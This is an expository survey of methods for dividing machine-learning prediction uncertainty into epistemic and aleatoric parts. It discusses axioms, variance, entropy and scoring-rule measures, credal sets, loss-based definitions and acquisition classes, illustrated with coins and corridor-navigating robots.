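The simplest way to satisfy A5 is to use variance, because shifting a distribution doesn't change its variance. Sale and colleagues extend the variance split to problems with many classes by treating each class as a yes-or-no question. If pₖ is the probability of class k, then

- aleatoric uncertainty for class k = average of pₖ(1 − pₖ)
- epistemic uncertainty for class k = variance of pₖ

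The overall measures are sums over the classes, and the designer can give more weight to some of them, such as a disease that is dangerous to miss.

The epistemic part satisfies A0, A1, A5 and strict A3. It fails A2, which Sale and colleagues call hard to satisfy and controversial. Like mutual information, it peaks at the two-point belief, where it equals 1/4. For the uniform belief, the epistemic part is 1/12 and the aleatoric part is 1/6, so ignorance still does not count as mostly epistemic. Their theorem lists strict A3 among the properties satisfied, but the proof covers only the epistemic part. The total variance fails strict A3, as total entropy does, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on its average probability.

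The change makes little difference to at least one common task. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks and tested how well each epistemic measure picked out images from an unfamiliar collection. They scored each measure by the probability that it gives a random unfamiliar image a higher value than a random familiar one. Variance scored 0.882 and mutual information 0.895 in one test. In another, they scored 0.959 and 0.969, and they differed by 0.001 in the remaining two.

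Toure and Stephens explain that the variance of a class's probability can't exceed μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average probability of that class. For a disease with an average probability of 1%, the limit is 0.0099, however much the candidates disagree. A measure that satisfies A5 therefore can't increase much when the candidates disagree about rare events.

Suppose that two candidate models give a robot's chance of a violation as 0.45 and 0.55 in one corridor, and as 0.01 and 0.11 in another. The variance of the estimates is 0.0025 in both corridors. The mutual information is 0.007 bits in the first and 0.037 bits in the second, about five times as much. The two estimates in the second corridor differ by a factor of 11, and a designer might well want a measure that reflects this. But if each violation does one unit of harm, the gap in expected harm is 0.1 in both corridors, and of the two measures,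 only variance is also equal in both.

Toure and Stephens divide the variance for each class by 2μ to make rare classes comparable with common ones. The sum over classes approximates the mutual information in nats and violates A5 by design. They tested the measure on 39,970 retinal photographs from people screened for diabetic eye disease. Their network could refer uncertain cases to a doctor, and they wanted to minimize the risk that it would classify an eye that needed treatment as safe without referring the patient. Referring cases by the new measure, computed only for the grades that need treatment, reduced this risk by 34.7% compared with mutual information and by 56.2% compared with variance. Some of the gain over mutual information may come from focusing on those grades, which a single overall number can't do.

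### Measures from other scoring rules

Entropy and variance are two cases of a general recipe. A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when forecasters report what they truly believe. Given any such rule, Sale and colleagues suggest the following definitions:

- total uncertainty = the lowest expected loss for someone who knows only Q
- aleatoric uncertainty = the expected loss for someone who will learn the true probabilities before forecasting
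- epistemic uncertainty = the difference between the two

The logarithmic loss, −log p(y), gives the entropy split, and squared error gives the variance split. In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) apply this method to each class separately, so that a designer can choose a loss that suits the decision.

However, no choice of loss will satisfy A2 if a mean-preserving spread must count as more uncertainty. For a fixed forecast, the expected loss is linear in the true probabilities. The lowest expected loss is the minimum of these linear functions over all forecasts, so it is concave. By the argument already used for entropy, the epistemic part never falls under a mean-preserving spread, and for a strictly proper rule it always rises.

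This result is known in economics from the study of experiments, and QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* traces one form of it to work by DeGroot in 1962. In that form, the more informative of two experiments reduces expected uncertainty at least as much as the other under every concave measure of uncertainty. Here the experiment is learning the coin's true bias. A forecaster with the two-point belief learns everything about the next flip from it, and a forecaster with the uniform belief learns much less.

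*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) uses the recipe to answer the criticism, and argues that the axioms are demands on the loss. A designer who accepts the logarithmic loss also accepts that a step from 0.89 to 0.99 matters more than one from 0.5 to 0.6, because the first changes the odds from about 8:1 to 99:1 and the second only from 1:1 to 3:2. Someone who insists on A5 is asking for a loss like squared error, under which equal steps in probability count equally. This explains well why the measures differ, but it doesn't establish which loss an agent should have, and the numbers in the split can't be settled until someone chooses one.

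Their derivation also produces a third term. Alamri and colleagues score the true probabilities against outcomes that the candidate models generate, so the loss is high when the models expect things that rarely happen. With logarithmic loss, the average score is

KL(p̄ ‖ truth) + mutual information + expected entropy.

Every member of ensemble A gave a violation a probability of 0.5 when the true probability was 0.9, so the mutual information is zero but the extra term is 0.74 bits. Nobody can compute the extra term without knowing the true probability, and Alamri and colleagues treat it as an external check on the model, separate from either kind of uncertainty.

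Some proposed measures do not follow the recipe. One of them averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence between every pair of candidates, whereas mutual information compares each candidate with the mean. Alamri and colleagues show that this average is about twice the mutual information when the candidates are close together. It grows much faster when they are far apart. For ensemble B, with predictions of 0.05 and 0.95, it is 1.91 bits, compared with 0.71 bits of mutual information and a total entropy of 1 bit. For the two-point belief it is infinite, because each candidate gives zero probability to the outcome that the other gives probability 1. This may suit a designer who wants strong disagreement to stand out, but the epistemic part is then no longer a share of the total entropy.

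### Whether the parts should add up

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether total uncertainty should equal the sum of its epistemic and aleatoric parts. If ideal measures of all three share a scale with a maximum of 1 bit, then total and epistemic uncertainty should both be 1 bit for a forecaster who has seen no data about a coin. The aleatoric part must then be 0 for the parts to add up to the total. But the coin may be fair, in which case its true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit.

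They conclude that the total minus the epistemic part can at best be a lower bound on the aleatoric uncertainty. As data accumulate, the total should fall towards the true aleatoric uncertainty and the lower bound should rise towards it. The measure that Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe follows this pattern, and its aleatoric part grows with repeated flips of a fair coin. Expected entropy need not follow it, and Wimmer and colleagues report experiments with image classifiers in which expected entropy often started high and fell.

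The argument is valid, but much depends on its premise that all of an ignorant forecaster's uncertainty is epistemic, which is stronger than A2. Someone who defines epistemic uncertainty as the part that would vanish on learning the true bias has good reason to reject this premise, because learning that the coin is fair would remove none of the uncertainty. On that definition, the uniform belief includes an estimate of 0.72 bits for the aleatoric part, and the sum is correct. Wimmer and colleagues reply that this estimate depends on the same belief as the epistemic part, so the two are not separate components. That is true, but the two numbers still add up to the total uncertainty.

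Measures based on distance don't require epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to add up to the total. Sale and several co-authors developed them in the same work that the axiom about certain outcomes comes from. They measure each kind of uncertainty by how far the weight in a belief must move, on average, to remove it. Removing epistemic uncertainty means moving all the weight to a single candidate, and removing aleatoric uncertainty means moving it to candidates that give one outcome probability 1. To remove both, all the weight must go to one such candidate.

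If a belief is split evenly between probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 for heads, gathering the weight at 0.7 moves it by 0.1 on average, which is the epistemic uncertainty. Moving the belief to "certainly heads" shifts one half by 0.4 and the other by 0.2, an average of 0.3. This removes the aleatoric uncertainty and, here, the epistemic uncertainty too, so the aleatoric part and the total are both 0.3. The two parts sum to 0.4, more than the total. For a coin, the epistemic distance satisfies A5 but, like the other measures, fails A2, since it is 0.25 for the uniform belief and 0.5 for the two-point belief. It satisfies only the weak version of A3, because some spreads leave it unchanged.

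*On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) builds its measures for numerical outcomes from the smallest sets of values that contain a given share of the probability. These measures satisfy a modified list of axioms, which again includes only the weak version of the spreading axiom. Some mean-preserving spreads even reduce the total uncertainty these measures give.

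### Sets of candidates without weights

All these repairs keep the second-order distribution and change only the measure applied to it. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that the distribution itself may be the problem, because a uniform distribution can represent either ignorance of the bias or knowledge that every bias is equally common, and no formula applied to it can distinguish the two. They cite Dubois, Prade and Smets, who argued in 1996 for richer ways to represent partial ignorance.

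A classic argument supports the same conclusion. Someone who knows nothing about the bias p also knows nothing about p², the chance of two heads in a row. A uniform belief about p implies a 50% chance that p² is below 0.25, while a uniform belief about p² implies a 25% chance. These beliefs contradict each other, and the forecaster has no reason to prefer either. The argument also weakens the case for A2, because if a uniform belief doesn't represent ignorance, there is less reason to require that uncertainty be highest for that belief.

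A credal set avoids the choice because it is a set of candidate probability distributions with no weights attached. For a completely unknown coin, it contains every bias from 0 to 1, so the entropy could be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit. One simple split takes the highest entropy in the set as the total uncertainty, the lowest as the aleatoric part and the gap between them as the epistemic part. The unknown coin then has 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty and none that is definitely aleatoric, as the critics wanted.

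Similar problems arise here. The gap violates A5 by much more than mutual information does. It is 0.12 bits for the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.39 bits for the interval from 0.45 to 0.85. The two intervals have the same length, but length isn't measured in bits, so it can't be subtracted from an entropy. Researchers also usually require credal sets to be convex, a convention that Alamri and colleagues connect with the work of Peter Walley. A convex set that contains two candidates also contains every mixture of them, so a set with "certainly heads" and "certainly tails" must contain every bias in between, which makes it identical to the set for the unknown coin.

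Without weights on the probabilities in a credal set, both learning and acting need an extra rule. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the data strictly exclude only biases of 0 and 1. To narrow the set further, the forecaster has to decide how improbable the data must be under a bias before discarding that bias. Now suppose a robot is deciding whether to enter a corridor, where a violation means a loss of 10 units and the credal set for its probability runs from 0.05 to 0.95. The expected loss is between 0.5 and 9.5. If the limit on expected loss is 8, a robot that plans for the worst case will stay out, while one that puts equal weight on the two ends will expect a loss of 5 and go in.

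## The view that the split depends on the model and the decision

According to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, modellers call an uncertainty epistemic if they see a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if they don't. Engineers find the labels useful because they show which uncertainties somebody could work on. Defenders and critics of the standard formulas both assume instead that a prediction's uncertainty divides into chance and ignorance in one correct way.

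Taken literally, this view implies that if the laboratory runs out of money to flip the magician's coin, the uncertainty about its bias becomes aleatoric, although neither the coin nor anyone's beliefs have changed. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, trace an argument of this kind to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, in which an uncertainty is epistemic until the agent stops asking questions, then becomes aleatoric, and becomes epistemic again if the agent thinks of a new question.

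A milder reading, which is easier to defend, is that the labels depend on the model but not on anyone's intentions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, quote Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen as saying that the two concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

### A sensor in the corridor

Suppose a robot violates a safety limit on half of its trips through a corridor. Over thousands of trips, it has recorded only whether a violation occurred. It puts the chance of a violation at 0.5, and further trips will not change that forecast. An engineer then fits a sensor that detects whether the floor is wet, which it is half the time. The robot does not know that the chance of a violation is 0.95 on a wet floor and 0.05 on a dry one.

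The robot knows that the two rates average 0.5, but any rate from 0 to 1 on a wet floor fits its records. If it weights these rates evenly, its belief is the same as for the magician's coin. In bits, the standard formulas give:

| State of the robot | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor, thousands of trips | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New sensor, no trips with it yet | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
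| Sensor, thousands of trips with it | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The corridor is the same in all three rows. With the sensor, some of the uncertainty that had seemed aleatoric became epistemic, and experience then removed it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also expect that adding a feature will generally lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data to fit.

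The example also shows that it is incomplete to define aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that remains once the true outcome probabilities are known. The true probability of a violation is 0.5 for a trip through this corridor and 0.95 for a trip through it on a wet floor. Both figures are correct, so the definition doesn't determine a single amount of aleatoric uncertainty until someone specifies which facts about the trip are given. After that, the amount doesn't depend on anyone's model or plans.

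One could object that a new sensor changes the prediction problem, so the answer should be expected to change too. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore turn to chatbots, whose input is a string of text both before and after a clarifying question. A user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out may not have said in which country. The uncertainty is irreducible given only the text so far, but the chatbot can remove it by asking. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries contain ambiguities like this one. The objection still partly applies, since the longer conversation is a different input. But knowing that the uncertainty is irreducible given the current text doesn't help a designer decide whether the chatbot should ask.

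### A model that is too simple

A richer class of models can have the same effect as a new sensor. Suppose a robot's braking distance in metres is exactly the square of its speed, so it takes 1, 4 and 9 metres to stop from speeds of 1, 2 and 3. Its model fits a straight line and learns one noise level for all speeds. After endless trials at the three speeds, the line settles at 0.67, 4.67 and 8.67 metres. The average squared error is 0.22, and the model predicts noise of that variance. The variance split then gives 0.22 of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, even though the process has no randomness.

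This error, which Kirchhof and colleagues call model bias, fits neither category well, because it does not come from chance and more trials will not remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman separate it from the effects of scarce data. Their "approximation uncertainty" is doubt about how close the fitted line is to the best line, and their "model uncertainty" is doubt about how close the best line is to the truth. They class both as epistemic, since a better choice of model would help. Other researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever the best model in the chosen class cannot predict, which makes the 0.22 aleatoric.

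The size of the epistemic part also depends on the class of models, and a stronger assumption about that class leaves less uncertainty whether or not the assumption is true. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a learner that must find a rectangle separating positive from negative examples. The data determine the labels of two of three new cases if the learner considers only upright rectangles, but none of them if it also considers tilted ones.

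Hüllermeier and Waegeman think that model uncertainty nearly disappears for large neural networks, because such networks can represent almost any function. Approximation uncertainty grows, however, especially where data are sparse. Flexibility would fix the braking model, but the robot still couldn't detect a wet floor if no input carried that information. Flexibility also doesn't help if somebody swaps the coin halfway through the flips.

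*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) puts such doubts in a separate category, ontological uncertainty, which concerns whether the variables, categories and class of models are adequate. The usual checks do not account for it. Averaging over several models, for example, covers only the models the analyst has listed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think it is impractical to analyse fully which class of models is right, and point out that learning anything from data always requires some assumptions.

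### Seven definitions and one braking robot

Kirchhof and colleagues collected seven definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty from the literature. We can see how far they diverge by applying each one to the straight-line model after endless trials at all three speeds.

| Definition | Result for the braking model |
|---|---|
| Epistemic: how many models still fit the data | Minimal, since one line remains |
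| Epistemic: how much the plausible models disagree | 0 |
| Epistemic: how far the input is from the training data | Low at the tested speeds |
| Epistemic: total uncertainty minus aleatoric | 0 or 0.22, depending on the definition of aleatoric |
| Aleatoric: error of the best model in the class | 0.22 |
| Aleatoric: spread of the outcomes at each input | 0 |
| Both: labels for what the practitioner intends to reduce | Epistemic if the engineer plans to try a curve, otherwise aleatoric |

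Kirchhof and colleagues warn that practitioners who label an uncertainty aleatoric, and so not worth reducing, may overlook a richer model or a new source of data that could reduce it. They still find the terms useful for choosing training data, but they ask anyone who uses them to define them and state the purpose they serve.

ICLR Blogposts also describe two approaches that don't divide uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric. The first is to list the sources of uncertainty, and a survey of language processing lists eleven. The second is to design a separate measure for each task, because the best measure for detecting wrong answers may not be the best for deciding when to withhold an answer.

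### Uncertainty as expected loss

Bickford Smith and colleagues also start from the task, and they derive the measure from it. In the full version of their paper, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, someone has to choose an action a without knowing a fact z, and a loss ℓ(a, z) gives the harm done by each combination. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss under the person's beliefs p. They define the uncertainty in p as that lowest expected loss:

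h(p) = minimum over a of E[ℓ(a, z)],

where E is the average over z under p. They credit the idea to earlier statisticians, including DeGroot and Dawid.

The familiar measures follow from particular losses. If the action is to name a number and the loss is squared error, then for any choice of a

E[(a − z)²] = (a − mean)² + variance.

Suppose a person believes that an outcome follows the distribution p. If they must predict a single number and the loss is squared error, the best choice is the mean of p, and the remaining expected loss is the variance. If they must report a probability distribution and the loss is logarithmic, the best choice is p itself, and the remaining expected loss is the entropy. Two people with identical beliefs but different decisions to make may therefore be right to use different measures of uncertainty.

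So far this resembles the recipe based on proper scoring rules, except that the action can be something other than a forecast, such as braking or calling a doctor. The larger difference is in how the two approaches split uncertainty. The scoring-rule recipe measures how much the loss would fall if the learner knew the true probabilities. Bickford Smith and colleagues measure how much it would fall after further data, given how the learner will actually collect and use them.

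Let pₙ be the beliefs after n observations. Another m observations change the uncertainty by h(pₙ) − h(pₙ₊ₘ), and the average of this over the data that the world would really supply is the expected uncertainty reduction. Letting m grow without limit gives

h(pₙ) = reducible part + irreducible part,

where the irreducible part is the average uncertainty that endless data would leave. The calculation needs a loss, a method that turns data into predictions and a policy for collecting the data. It does not need a second-order distribution, so it also applies to a single network.

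If the braking robot tests its brakes only at speeds 1 and 2, a straight line fits perfectly and the predicted variance falls towards zero. With trials at all three speeds, the variance stays at 0.22. The irreducible part therefore depends on the robot's policy for choosing test speeds. According to Bickford Smith and colleagues, this dependence should vanish if the model is correct, the updating is exactly Bayesian and the data cover all the inputs densely. Any error in the model or the updating can make the irreducible part depend on the policy again.

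The robot that tested only at low speeds also predicts that it will stop from speed 3 in 7 metres, when it will actually take 9. Its uncertainty and the spread of the real outcomes are both close to zero, but its squared error is 4. Bickford Smith and colleagues distinguish these three quantities and conclude that uncertainty alone doesn't reliably show whether to trust a model, so someone has to test the model against outside data.

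### How well the standard formulas estimate the parts

Nobody has infinite data, so any figure for the reducible part is an estimate. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that if infinite data would single out one candidate, expected entropy is a Bayes estimator of the entropy that would remain, and mutual information is a Bayes estimator of the fall in entropy.

A Bayes estimator is the guess with the lowest expected penalty under the forecaster's beliefs. The proofs use squared error as the penalty, which makes the best guess the average over the candidates. With absolute error, the best guess would be the median. For the magician's coin, with every bias equally likely, the irreducible part would then be 0.81 bits instead of 0.72.

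The estimates can be far off after a single flip. Suppose the magician's coin is in fact fair and lands heads on its first flip. The forecast for heads rises to 2/3, with a total entropy of 0.92 bits. The formulas divide this into 0.72 bits of expected entropy and 0.20 bits of mutual information. But endless flips would bring the forecast back to 1/2, where the entropy is 1 bit. The true irreducible part is therefore 1 bit and the true reducible part is −0.08 bits, because more data will make the forecaster less sure of the next flip. Mutual information is never negative, so it gets the direction of this change wrong.

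Bickford Smith and colleagues measured these errors for a fair coin and a normally distributed quantity after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, with 50 repeats. They used correct models and exact inference, so the errors came only from having too little data and shrank as the data grew. Even under these ideal conditions, the estimates are least reliable when the forecaster knows least, which is when a designer most wants to use them.

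They also found that mutual information comes closer to measuring how much one more real observation would reveal about the model's parameters. After the first head from the fair coin, that amount is 0.12 bits. The estimate of 0.20 bits is too high, but it is much closer to 0.12 than to −0.08.

This helps explain why, in Bickford Smith and colleagues' active learning experiments, choosing data by mutual information produced better models than choosing by total entropy, even though total entropy was usually the better estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty. A learner that selects a few labels at a time needs an estimate of how much the next label will teach it, and the long-run fall matters little. They do not claim that this holds everywhere, and they add that learners can do better still by choosing data for what they reveal about the predictions of interest rather than about the parameters.

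### Stop or go

The decision matters most when some disagreements have no bearing on it. Suppose a robot at the entrance to a corridor can stop, which costs 1, or go, which costs 10 if a violation occurs and nothing otherwise. Going is cheaper on average if the probability of a violation is below 0.1. Compare two ensembles, each with two equally weighted members:

| | Members predict 0.2 and 0.4 | Members predict 0.02 and 0.18 |
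|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Variance of the predictions | 0.01 | 0.0064 |
| Mutual information | 0.035 bits | 0.058 bits |
| Lowest expected loss now | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss after learning which member is right | 1 | 0.6 |
| Saving | 0 | 0.4 |

When the members predict 0.2 and 0.4, the robot should stop whichever is right, so settling the disagreement doesn't reduce the expected loss. When they predict 0.02 and 0.18, the robot should go if the lower figure is right, at an expected loss of 0.2, and stop if the higher one is right, at a loss of 1. Settling the disagreement then reduces the expected loss by 0.4, from 1 to an average of 0.6, even though these predictions are closer together than the first pair.

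Variance ranks the two disagreements in the wrong order here. Mutual information ranks them correctly, but only by coincidence, because its formula doesn't include the costs. If a violation cost 3 instead of 10, the robot should go whenever the probability is below one third. Settling the disagreement between 0.2 and 0.4 would then save 0.1, and settling the one between 0.02 and 0.18 would save nothing. Mutual information would be unchanged, so its ranking would now be wrong.

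How much of the 0.4 the robot can obtain depends on the data it can collect. Suppose it can make one supervised trip, during which a person prevents any harm and records whether there would have been a violation. A violation would raise the forecast to 0.164, and the robot would stop. A trip without one would lower the forecast to 0.093, and the robot would go. The average loss would fall from 1 to 0.936, so the robot would obtain 0.064 of the 0.4. If no such trip is possible, the disagreement is just as large, but none of it is reducible.

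This account requires the designer to specify a loss. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to know what the loss should be, and a model with many users informs many decisions. Entropy is a reasonable default when nobody knows what the predictions will be used for. There is little reason to use it for a robot when the losses from stopping and from a violation have been specified.

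### Whether relativity is a defect

One reply is that the split can depend on the model and the decision and still be well defined. Speed depends on a frame of reference, but it is well defined once the frame is specified. Alamri and colleagues, who derive their measures from a chosen loss, similarly argue that measures based on different losses can disagree without contradicting one another. By the same reasoning, both figures for the robot in the corridor are right, with no epistemic uncertainty without the sensor and 0.28 bits with it.

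This view answers the objection that the split is vague. It also means that a figure for epistemic uncertainty is incomplete unless it is reported with the inputs, the class of models, the learning method, the loss and the acquisition class (the set of ways more data may be collected).

The reply is less helpful when the model is misspecified. If someone states that their model fits straight lines, readers learn which split was computed, but not that braking distances follow a curve. Even with every assumption stated, the robot that tested its brakes only at low speeds could still overshoot by two metres.

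Some engineers go further and doubt that the labels matter. In 2012 PNNL, a US national laboratory, described the view that an ambiguous label is unimportant if it does not affect the information a study gives decision-makers. It set out to test this by sorting the same uncertainties in different ways and checking whether the conclusions of a safety analysis changed. The question matters in practice because keeping the two kinds separate is laborious. In a review published by National Academies Press, a panel expected handling uncertainty to take up much if not most of the work in the method it examined for estimating earthquake hazard.

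In the corridor example, the label matters only if somebody acts on it. With the original losses, a robot without the sensor should always stop, for a loss of 1 per trip. With the sensor and enough experience, it can go when the floor is dry, for an expected loss of 0.5, and stop when it is wet, so its average loss is 0.75. An engineer who attributed the violations to chance and looked no further would have left the average loss 0.25 higher than necessary.

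## Whether epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data removes

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty by what would remove it. Kendall and Gal describe it as uncertainty that "can be explained away given enough data". Hüllermeier and Waegeman, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call it the reducible part of the total uncertainty and aleatoric uncertainty the irreducible part. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, suggests that reducibility could even define both kinds.

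Epistemic uncertainty can be defined by its source, as ignorance of the true outcome probabilities, or by its reducibility, as the part that more data removes. Both definitions fit the magician's coin. But *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) argues that source and reducibility are separate dimensions, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that classifying uncertainty by one or the other can give completely different results.

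### A corridor the data never reach

Young's proof uses two regions, which we can picture as corridors. Suppose a robot has made all its trips in the north corridor, where half of them end in a violation at random. In the south corridor, either every trip ends in a violation or none does, depending on a hidden fact J, such as whether a low beam crosses it. The robot assigns a probability of one half to the beam being there, and the beam has no effect on trips north. The robot must now predict whether its first trip south will end in a violation.

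A violation in the north corridor is equally likely with or without the beam, so by Bayes' rule the robot's belief about the beam stays at one half however many trips it makes there. For the south corridor, the robot therefore still holds the two-point belief, with an expected entropy of 0 and a mutual information of log 2, or 1 bit. A single trip south reduces the mutual information to 0.

Young concludes that nobody can consistently hold both of these positions:

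- Measure: epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information.
- Definition: epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data.

The whole bit of uncertainty is epistemic under the measure, but none of it is under the definition. If there are only two kinds of uncertainty, the definition would make it aleatoric. Yet the expected entropy is zero, and anyone who knew about the beam could predict the trip with certainty.

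The proof is correct, and it does not rely on a poor approximation or a shortage of data. If epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the true outcome probabilities, then the bit is epistemic, and it is wrong to define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes.

### Acquisition classes

The robot could remove its uncertainty by going south, so whether the uncertainty is reducible depends on where the robot is allowed to go. Young makes this precise with acquisition classes. A plan is a rule for collecting further observations, and its choices can depend on earlier results. An acquisition class is a set of plans that always includes collecting nothing. The irreducible epistemic uncertainty under a class is the lowest expected mutual information its plans can reach, with no limit on the number of observations. It is 1 bit if the only trips in the class are north and 0 if the class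 also includes a trip south.

This gives a three-way division:

- Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected entropy.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty is the part of the mutual information that unlimited data from the present source would remove.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty is the further part that a richer acquisition class would remove.

The table below splits the uncertainty in three predictions into epistemic and aleatoric parts, measured in bits. In the last row, a violation is 90% likely with the beam and 10% likely without it.

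| Prediction | Aleatoric | Sample-reducible | Mechanism-reducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flip of the magician's coin | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 |
| South corridor, beam decides the outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| South corridor, beam shifts the odds | 0.47 | 0 | 0.53 |

The three parts add up to the total only if the richer class can remove all the remaining ignorance. If nobody can inspect the south corridor before the robot's only trip there, the robot is ignorant of a fixed fact, and no available plan will help. *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (2026), which proposes labels for a language that engineers use to describe complex systems, allows for this by sorting epistemic uncertainty into fully reducible, partially reducible and irreducible.

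The idea of uncertainty that depends on where a learner may sample is older than Young's paper. In *Transductive Active Learning*, Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024) study learners that can sample only in one region but must predict outside it. One application is a machine that may try only settings already believed to be safe. They define the irreducible uncertainty at a point as the variance that would remain after learning everything about the permitted region.

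Suppose the slipperiness of two floors is normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, and a robot may test only one floor. Even if it learns that floor's slipperiness exactly, 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the variance in the other's remains. Hübotter and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the unknown function and the noise, their rules for choosing samples reduce the uncertainty to the minimum possible with the permitted samples. Young's corridors are an extreme case, because testing the permitted region gives no information about the other region.

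### When a few trips go south

The inconsistency is exact only if none of the data come from the south corridor. Suppose instead that a share η of trips goes there at random. If the beam decides the outcome, a single such trip is enough, so the expected mutual information after n trips is 1 bit times the chance that all of them went north:

(1 − η)ⁿ bits.

For any η above zero, this falls towards zero and the measure and the definition eventually agree again, but that may take a very large number of trips. If one trip in 1,000 goes south, the robot can expect 0.90 bits to remain after 100 trips, 0.37 after 1,000 and less than 0.0001 after 10,000.

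When the beam only shifts the odds, a trip south is less informative. The mutual information starts at 0.53 bits and falls on average to 0.21 after one trip south, 0.12 after two and 0.06 after three. Young proves upper and lower bounds for this case, and both shrink geometrically. On average, at least a quarter of the initial mutual information remains until the expected number of trips south reaches about 0.8. The number of trips needed therefore grows in proportion to 1/η, and a robot with a fixed budget may be no better off than one that never goes south.

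### The value of one observation

Young also derives a formula for how much any observation reduces the epistemic part. Let Y be the outcome to predict and Z a further observation. Write I(J; Y) for the mutual information between J and Y, and I(J; Y | Z) for the average that remains after seeing Z. All of these quantities also take the existing data as given. The information that Y and Z together carry about J is the same in whichever order they arrive, so

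I(J; Z) + I(J; Y | Z) = I(J; Y) + I(J; Z | Y).

Rearranging gives

fall in epistemic uncertainty = I(J; Y) − I(J; Y | Z) = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y).

The value of an observation is therefore the information it gives about J, minus the information it would still give about J to someone who already knew the outcome. If the beam determines the outcome, a supervised trip south gives 1 bit about J, but 0 bits to someone who already knew how the next trip would end, so its value is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

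Now suppose J also includes the color of the south corridor's walls, which is equally likely to be white or grey and does not affect the robot. A photograph of the walls also reveals 1 bit about J. But someone who already knew the outcome of the next trip would still learn that bit from the photograph, so it is worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits for this prediction. Applied to J as a whole, the active learning rule of Houlsby and colleagues would score the trip and the photograph equally because it uses only I(J; Z). Young proposes choosing observations by the full difference.

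Young calls the subtracted term "redundancy", which is misleading. The term is largest for observations like the photograph, whose information has nothing to do with the outcome, and is zero when the observation and the outcome reveal the same thing about J.

### Data that raise the epistemic part

The difference can be negative. In Young's example, J and Y are independent fair bits, like two flipped coins hidden under cups, and the task is to predict Y. A sensor reports only their exclusive-or, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ.

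| | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| After the announcement | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Seeing the left coin would not help to predict the right one before the announcement, but would be enough to determine it afterwards. The announcement alone gives no information about the left coin, but anyone who knew the right coin could work out the left one from it. The formula therefore gives 0 − 1 = −1 bit.

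Young describes such data as creating epistemic uncertainty, but the total has not changed. The announcement turned a bit of aleatoric uncertainty into a bit of epistemic uncertainty, as the new floor sensor did for the robot in the corridor. The forecaster is better off, because looking under the left cup has become useful. Another form of the identity makes this clear:

fall in epistemic uncertainty = I(Z; Y) − I(Z; Y | J).

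I(Z; Y) is the average fall in total uncertainty, and I(Z; Y | J) is the average fall in the expected entropy. The epistemic part rises when an observation lowers the expected entropy more than it lowers total uncertainty.

*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) shows that the mutual information can't rise on average if observations are independent of one another given the model's parameters, as successive coin flips are given the bias. This is because I(Z; Y | J) is then zero when J stands for those parameters. The mutual information can still rise after a particular result. For example, when the beam only shifts the odds, it is 0.21 bits after one trip south and returns to 0.53 bits if the next trip has the opposite result.

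Young's formal definition of a prediction problem includes the same independence assumption. If the assumption holds, more trips north have exactly zero value and can't do harm. The referee's announcement violates the assumption because it depends on the right coin even for someone who has seen the left one.

Young's experiment with Gaussian processes is another counterexample. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. Young used two, with J determining which one produced the curve. The two processes are identical for inputs between −3 and 3, where all the data lie, but beyond that range one produces curves with larger swings. At an input of 4, the average mutual information between J and the outcome rose from 0.01154 nats with 2 data points to 0.01446 nats with 32. It rose at every step in between (p < 10⁻⁹ for each).

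We cannot tell from the data which process produced the curve, but we can learn its shape near the edge of the range. The prediction at 4 under each process then becomes sharper, so the difference between the predictions matters more. Young concludes that data from the usual source "strictly hurts" in this case.

That conclusion depends on what J includes. Young counts only ignorance of the process as epistemic, so the expected entropy includes ignorance of the curve itself as well as measurement noise. But the curve is fixed, though unknown, and the data reduce uncertainty about it. If J included the curve, the observations would be independent given J, so the result of Fellaji and colleagues would apply and the epistemic part would fall on average as data arrived. The total uncertainty falls on average under either choice, so the extra data do not make the forecasts worse.

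### A test for ignorance that the data cannot reduce

If data from the usual source are equally likely under every candidate, Young's identity implies that the expected mutual information never falls as more of these data are collected. A clear fall therefore shows that the data distinguish the candidates. Young bases a statistical test on this. The test estimates the mutual information for a small and a large dataset, and rejects the hypothesis of irreducible ignorance if the fall exceeds a threshold that keeps the chance of a false rejection at or below 5%.

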